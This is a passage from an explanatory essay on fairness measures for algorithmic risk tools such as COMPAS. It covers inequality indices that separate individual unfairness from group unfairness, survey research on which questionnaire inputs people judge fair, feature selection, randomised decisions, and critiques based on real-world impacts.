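E = (e − d²) / [2(1 + d)²].

For a given error rate, the index falls as more of the mistakes go in people's favour.

### How much unfairness lies between groups

Speicher and colleagues trained three common kinds of classifier on the Adult census records (44,434 people) and the COMPAS data (5,786 people), then varied the share of people each classifier rejected. For a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, total unfairness peaked at about 0.6, while the part between groups defined by race and gender never exceeded 0.01.

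They suspected that the between-group part was small because there are far fewer groups than people. Finer groups raised its share of the total, but it stayed at around a tenth or less even with 18 groups defined by gender, race and age. The split can still help a designer choose between classifiers. On the COMPAS data, the three classifiers had similar accuracy (65% to 67%) and similar total unfairness (0.134 to 0.151), but for some groupings, much less of the random forest's unfairness was between groups.

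A group disparity can be large even when its share of total inequality is small. For the real COMPAS scores, Gummadi's counts give a total inequality of 0.18, of which 0.002, or 1%, is inequality between black and white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, however, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. The between-group share is so small because every mistake creates inequality between individuals, while the two kinds of mistake partly cancel in a group's average benefit.

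Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, found a similar pattern when language models recommended films and music. They used the Atkinson index, which is related to generalized entropy and also splits into two parts. For film recommendations by the model GLM-4-9B, the index was 0.015 between 12 groups defined by gender, age and occupation, and 0.636 between individuals. But only 38% of users got at least one suitable film among their ten recommendations, so most had the lowest possible score, which made high inequality between individuals hard to avoid.

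The 2018 paper shows that reducing unfairness between groups can increase total unfairness. It uses the training method for disparate mistreatment to equalise false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. A false negative here is a person who would not reoffend but gets a high-risk label. As the constraint was tightened, between-group unfairness fell, but unfairness among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total unfairness also rose over part of the range.

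The paper also proves that this can happen in general. Among the classifiers that meet a required level of accuracy, one has the least total unfairness. If another has less between-group unfairness than that one, then minimising the between-group part alone must raise the total. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it does not establish how large the increase will be. In the COMPAS experiment the increase was slight, with the total staying between roughly 0.16 and 0.175.

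That seems a weak reason to stop equalising error rates across races. Speicher and colleagues accept that the law, or the wish to redress a particular prejudice, may justify focusing on groups. Gummadi's own working definition of discrimination is a disadvantage imposed because of group membership, whereas the index mostly measures ordinary error.

### Accuracy and individual fairness

A perfect classifier has an index of zero, because everyone's benefit is then 1. When perfect prediction is impossible, the fairest classifier by this measure may be very inaccurate. Suppose that 100 loan applicants look identical on paper and 10 of them deserve a loan. Rejecting them all is right 90 times and gives an index of 0.056, while accepting them all is right only 10 times but gives a lower index of 0.012. In the long version of the paper, Speicher and colleagues prove that accepting everyone minimises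 the index whenever fewer than half of such identical applicants are deserving.

The experiments agreed with the theory. As the classifiers rejected more people, accuracy rose and then fell, while unfairness kept rising. About 55% of the people in the COMPAS data did not reoffend, so labelling everyone low-risk would give an index of about 0.06, and labelling everyone high-risk would give about 0.61. A court that only minimised the index would therefore release everybody. The index is usable only with an accuracy requirement, which the paper's optimisation problem includes.

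### Similar people, similar decisions

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) first formalised individual fairness, the condition that Kim and colleagues later relaxed. It requires that two people's chances of a decision differ by at most d, the measure of how different they are for the task at hand. A lender can efficiently compute the most profitable classifier that meets this condition.

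Dwork and colleagues say that one of the most challenging aspects of their framework is justifying the assumption that the measure d is available. They imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. Researchers have since tried to learn it from data or from the judgements of ethics panels. But Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, report that individual fairness is still rare in deployed systems.

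Speicher and colleagues avoid the problem by treating two people as alike if they deserve the same label. They also object that the 2011 condition gives only a yes or no answer and ignores merit. Releasing every defendant satisfies it, and if a classifier satisfies it, so does one that reverses all its decisions. The objection about reversed decisions is good, though Dwork and colleagues never meant the condition to work alone and combined it with the decision maker's own goals. The objection about releasing everyone applies to the 2018 index too, because doing so can give the lowest score that an imperfect classifier can reach.

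### Choosing the benefits and trusting the labels

The paper assumes that the labels accurately reflect what each person deserves, so the doubts about reoffending records also apply to the index.

The benefit values are also a choice, as the paper acknowledges. They put an undeserved loan exactly as far above a correct decision as a wrongful refusal is below it, but the two distances need not be equal. In a companion paper, Gummadi and others set the benefit of a false positive at 1.5 instead of 2. With that value, the totals for the ten people become 0.15 and 0.24, and the between-group parts become 0.009 and 0.002. The ranking stays the same, but the second classifier no longer treats the groups equally.

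*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), the companion paper, addresses the levelling-down objection, which also applies here. An inequality index rates benefits of 0.8 for all five people as better than benefits of 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3, although four of the five do better under the second arrangement. The paper proposes a welfare measure that rises when benefits are higher as well as when they are more equal, based on what a cautious person would choose without knowing whose place they would occupy.

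The designer also chooses the parameter α, and higher values give more weight to differences among people with large benefits. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* scores one outcome as somewhat fairer by the Theil index, which is generalized entropy with α = 1, than by the Gini coefficient. A designer who reports a single score should therefore also report the choices behind it.

Researchers continue to use the approach. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses the index and its split to measure individual and group bias, and *GF-Score* (2026) applies inequality measures to how well a classifier withstands tampering with its inputs. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) keeps the difference between decision and label but returns to comparing two groups' averages, to match discrimination law. The second classifier is perfectly fair to all three groups by that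 measure, although it misjudges six of the ten people.

### Whether individuals and groups really conflict

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness don't conflict in principle, and that the real disagreement is about why groups differ. In his example, a college's applicants from one group score lower on the SAT, an American admissions test. If the college thinks that hardship lowers this group's scores by 100 points on average, it can treat an applicant from the group with 1,500 points as similar to an applicant from outside it with 1,600. Individual fairness then supports much the same admissions decisions as equal acceptance rates would. If the college instead attributes the gap to personal choices, it can compare raw scores, and it can also choose a group measure that allows unequal admission rates.

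Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue that the two are formally incompatible under standard definitions. If a model's scores differ between groups and a designer adjusts them to remove the difference, some people with the same original score must receive different results because of their group. The proof is sound, but it assumes that people with the same score are alike, which Binns thinks a college may have reason to deny.

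His argument also applies to the 2018 index, which uses the recorded labels as the measure of what people deserve. Someone who thinks injustice shaped those labels could correct them first, and might then find that equalising the groups lowers total unfairness. But that correction requires estimating how much of the difference between groups is due to injustice, and the index doesn't help with that estimate.

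## The COMPAS questionnaire and the fairness of inputs

The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 questions. None is about race, but some are about other people's crimes, such as whether a defendant's father or mother was ever arrested. Others cover school grades, unpaid bills and feeling left out. A tool could use all these answers and still make errors at equal rates for black and white defendants, so a test of error rates would not reveal that a parent's record had counted against someone.

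Gummadi complains in his 2018 slides that fairness notions based on outcomes ignore how decisions are made. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016), including Gummadi, object that such notions justify the means by the ends. They extend this objection to disparate treatment because it also compares the decisions that similar people receive.

The slides divide fairness into three parts. Distributive fairness concerns outcomes and covers everything in the first three cases. Procedural fairness concerns the process, including the privacy of the inputs and the diversity of the decision processes. Informational fairness is transparency about both, so that designers can understand a system, users can control it and regulators can verify it. Gummadi's joint papers on procedural fairness mostly address which inputs a system may use.

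### What people think of the questions

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people in the United States. Of these, 196 were experienced workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 380 came from a panel chosen to resemble the census population. Respondents read about a program that helps Florida judges decide on bail, then rated from 1 to 7 how fair it was for the program to use each of ten topics from the questionnaire. The table gives the Mechanical Turk results, with ratings of 5 to 7 counted as fair and 1 to 3 as unfair.

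| Topic | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of employment and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
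| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

A majority judged five of the ten topics unfair. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues' *Understanding and Accounting for Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a lecture in Gummadi's course, includes a slide with the claim that people consider "most" of the topics unfair. That is true only by average rating, which is below the neutral 4 for six topics.

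Anti-discrimination law, by contrast, protects people on the basis of listed attributes such as race and sex, which include none of the ten topics. A tool that relied on neighbourhood safety could still have a disparate impact, but the law would not prohibit the question itself.

### Eight properties behind the judgments

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggested eight properties of an input that might explain these judgments. In a pilot survey, respondents chose which properties were reasons for their ratings, and slides for a 2018 conference talk give the share for each property. The last column, from the main survey, shows how the odds of a "fair" judgment changed with each extra point a respondent gave the property on a seven-point scale.

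| Property | Question about the input | Cited as a reason | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does it matter for this decision? | 74% | 2.47 |
| Causes outcome | Can it cause someone to breach bail? | 43% | 1.29 |
| Reliability | Can anyone assess it reliably? | 41% | 1.27 |
| Privacy | Is it private? | 27% | 0.95 |
| Volitionality | Can a person change it by choice? | 23% | 1.18 |
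| Vicious cycle | Could using it trap people in crime? | 21% | 0.84 |
| Causes disparity | Could using it harm legally protected groups? | 17% | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Caused by group membership | Can belonging to such a group cause it? | 15% | 1.03 (not significant) |

Some of these concerns already appear elsewhere in the law. The paper took relevance, reliability and privacy from rules about what evidence a court may admit.

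A simple statistical model used respondents' ratings of the eight properties to predict whether they would call an input fair. It was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the panel. Always guessing "fair" would have been right for about 57% of the workers' judgments, so the properties explain much of how people judged fairness. The model cannot show whether the ratings led to the fairness judgments or the reverse, since someone who dislikes a question about their friends may call it irrelevant for that reason.

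Respondents disagreed most about causes. They reached little agreement on whether any input could cause a breach of bail, and even less on whether group membership could cause the input. Yet one model predicted most people's judgments well, which suggests that they weigh the properties similarly. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore hope that better data on causes could settle many disputes about fairness. This seems optimistic for volitionality, since data alone can't settle how much choice an addict or a poor tenant has. The disagreement about causes is also a problem for fairness methods that start from an agreed causal diagram.

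The two properties related to discrimination had no significant effect, but the survey in the 2016 paper suggests that people do care about it. In that survey, 100 Mechanical Turk workers answered questions about nine inputs in the Broward County data. Approval fell for all nine when the question added that the input would make black people more likely than white people to be assessed as high-risk. For juvenile felonies, it fell from 74% to 61%. People may care about disparities without being able to predict which inputs cause them.

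### Measuring the fairness of a set of inputs

The 2016 paper defines a classifier's procedural fairness as the share of people who consider every one of its inputs fair. If U is the set of people asked and U_f is the set who consider input f fair, a classifier with the inputs F scores

|⋂_{f∈F} U_f| / |U|.

Suppose five people judge three inputs. Nobody objects to prior offences, Ann and Bob object to the juvenile record, and Bob, Carl and Dana object to age. Eve accepts all three. A classifier that uses only prior offences scores 5/5. Adding the juvenile record lowers the score to 3/5, and adding age as well lowers it to 1/5, because only Eve is left. The final score is lower than the support for any single input.

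COMPAS would do badly by this measure. Only 21% of the Mechanical Turk workers considered education fair to use, so at most 21% could have approved of all ten topics. That maximum could be higher for the panel, which was more lenient overall.

Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, develop three versions of the measure:

- Feature-apriori fairness uses people's judgments before they hear anything about an input's effects.
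- Feature-accuracy fairness asks whether an input is fair if it makes predictions more accurate, and uses that answer for inputs that do.
- Feature-disparity fairness asks whether an input is fair even if it increases the disparity between groups, and again uses that answer only where it applies.

For some inputs, people's judgments of fairness depend heavily on whether the input improves accuracy. In the 2016 survey, 21% of respondents considered race fair to use, but 42% did if it improved accuracy. Under the same condition, approval for using gender rose from 26% to 55%, so a majority would accept an input that the law often forbids.

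### Choosing the inputs

A designer who wants both accuracy and approval has to choose which inputs to use. Each input can be included or left out, so n inputs allow 2ⁿ sets. The nine inputs in the Broward County data give 512 sets, and a computer can easily train a classifier on each, but the 30 inputs in the New York stop-and-frisk data give about 1.1 billion.

The measure has diminishing returns, a property mathematicians call submodularity, and this makes a shortcut possible. In the example, adding age to prior offences creates three new objectors, but adding it after the juvenile record creates only two, because Bob has already objected. Accuracy is roughly similar, since a new input usually helps less when the classifier already has many.

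The 2018 paper uses an algorithm by Iyer and Bilmes that repeatedly replaces the measure of objections with a simpler estimate, in which each input adds a fixed amount. The task is then like packing a knapsack, with inputs chosen to give as much accuracy as possible without exceeding a limit on unfairness. The algorithm's theoretical guarantees do not fully apply, because accuracy is only approximately submodular. But its results were close to the best possible on the nine Broward County inputs and the 16 most informative New York inputs, where the team could check every set. The team could not do this for all 30 New York inputs.

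In the 2016 experiment, restricting classifiers to inputs that people considered fair lowered their accuracy. The most accurate classifier was right 68.1% of the time and scored 0.12 for procedural fairness. The fairest classifier that used any inputs relied only on the number of prior offences, and it scored 0.95 and was right 63.0% of the time. A classifier with no inputs was right 55.6% of the time, so using only the fairest input gave up about 40% of the accuracy that inputs could add. Much of the difference comes from age, which predicts reoffending well but which only 44% of respondents thought fair to use. By comparison, equalising error rates in the same county had lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

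### Do fair inputs produce fair outcomes?

On both data sets, classifiers with high procedural fairness also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. The 2018 paper measured the difference by adding the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates. The error rates were probably similar because the inputs people approved of were only weakly correlated with race. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold in general, since an input can be widely accepted and still correlate strongly with race.

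The two could also go together for a less encouraging reason. A classifier with no inputs gives everyone the same label, so it scores perfectly on both. Removing informative inputs moves a classifier towards that useless extreme. Inputs that few people accept also don't always produce a large gap. The most accurate classifier in the 2016 experiment had a combined gap of only 0.23, even though just 12% of people accepted its inputs.

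### Judges chosen at random

Courts often assign cases to judges at random. In his slides, Gummadi asks whether random assignment keeps the system fair if each judge has equal error rates for different racial groups.

*On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) studies the same question for classifiers. If every classifier has equal acceptance rates across groups, so does a random choice among them, because each group's rate is an average of the same numbers. The same holds for false positive and false negative rates. Equality can fail for false discovery rates, because they depend on how many people each classifier flags.

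For example, suppose Judge A would label 10 men and 30 women high-risk and be right for 90% of each group, while Judge B would label 30 men and 10 women high-risk and be right for 50% of each. Each judge's labels are equally reliable for men and women, which is the kind of equality Northpointe relied on to defend COMPAS. But if a coin toss decides which judge gets each case, high-risk labels will be right for 60% of the men who get them and 80% of the women, because most of the men's labels come from the less reliable judge.

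Randomness can also make unfair rules fair on average. If one classifier accepts only women and another only men, a coin toss between them gives everyone the same chance of acceptance. In another of the paper's examples, any one rule used alone with equal acceptance rates is 50% accurate, while a coin toss between two unequal rules equalises the rates and is 75% accurate. A coin toss can also spread chances within a group. If two classifiers each accept a different half of the women, it gives every woman a 50% chance of acceptance.

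The coin toss between an all-women and an all-men rule is a poor example of fairness, though, because either rule decides cases by sex alone, which most people in the 2016 survey considered an unfair input. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) supports randomization for certain scarce goods but warns that it would be unjust or inappropriate in criminal justice, the setting of Gummadi's puzzle.

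### Whose judgments count

A majority may approve of an input that harms a minority. The 2016 survey had 84 white respondents and 16 non-white respondents, three of them black. When told that using prior offences would make black people more likely to be assessed as high-risk, 87% of the white respondents still considered it fair, compared with 63% of the others. Sixteen people are too few to establish a difference, as the paper acknowledges, but prior offences were the only input to its "most fair" classifier. Records of prior offences, like those of reoffending, depend on whom the police watch.

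The ratings also vary with politics. In the 2018 survey of 200 workers per data set, very conservative respondents rated the inputs as fairer than very liberal ones did, and their approval fell less when an input increased disparity. Much less is known about views outside the United States. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 studies, 23 of them in the United States, one in South Korea and one in China. People who have been through the bail system might answer differently from people who only read about it in a survey.

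*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) proposes that a fair system should pass formal checks and satisfy the people subject to its decisions. For COMPAS, that would mean asking defendants, who are a better choice than Mechanical Turk workers, although they have an interest in excluding whatever counts against them.

### Process beyond the list of inputs

The measure of approved inputs does not reflect how a classifier uses them. A rule that jails people with no prior offences would have the same feature-apriori score as one that releases them. Newer metrics address part of this problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) surveys measures based on feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. An auditor can use these estimates to check whether a system judges different people by consistent criteria.

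Other work links fairness to having a say in the decision. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) reports that participants in a study of the lending platform Kiva repeatedly brought up autonomy when they discussed fairness. A defendant who cannot correct a wrong answer or contest a score has a similar complaint, even if every question is acceptable.

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) argues that a fair process will not generally produce fair outcomes. It studies a system that repeatedly chooses among options that reward several parties differently, and it bases procedural fairness on whether those parties could reasonably reject a decision. It proves that this kind of fairness is incompatible with fairness defined by outcomes, so someone has to choose between them. The setting is far from bail, but the result supports the earlier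 team's caution about its COMPAS finding.

*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that people resist unfair outcomes less when they believe the process behind them was fair. A county could therefore gain public trust by removing the unpopular questions from a risk tool, while still jailing the same people.

Ben Green, who studies information and public policy at the University of Michigan, has a more basic objection to all such metrics. In *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism*, Green (2026) says the central premise of his book *Algorithmic Realism* is that people should judge an algorithm by "the impacts it generates in practice". He once worked on an algorithm meant to help prevent gun violence, and found that police departments were using similar systems to arrest people at risk instead of supporting them. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Data Science Playbook for Social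 Justice*, he adds that a tool can satisfy metrics for accuracy and fairness and still fail because its users misunderstand its output or do not want it.

This is a strong objection to treating any of the COMPAS measures as conclusive. A county cannot learn from equal error rates or approved questions whether judges follow the scores, or whether they respond to a high score with detention or with help. But a study of impacts would also require choosing a measure. Someone who compares how many black and white defendants a county detains after it adopts a tool must still decide whether to count every detention or only those of people who would not have reoffended.
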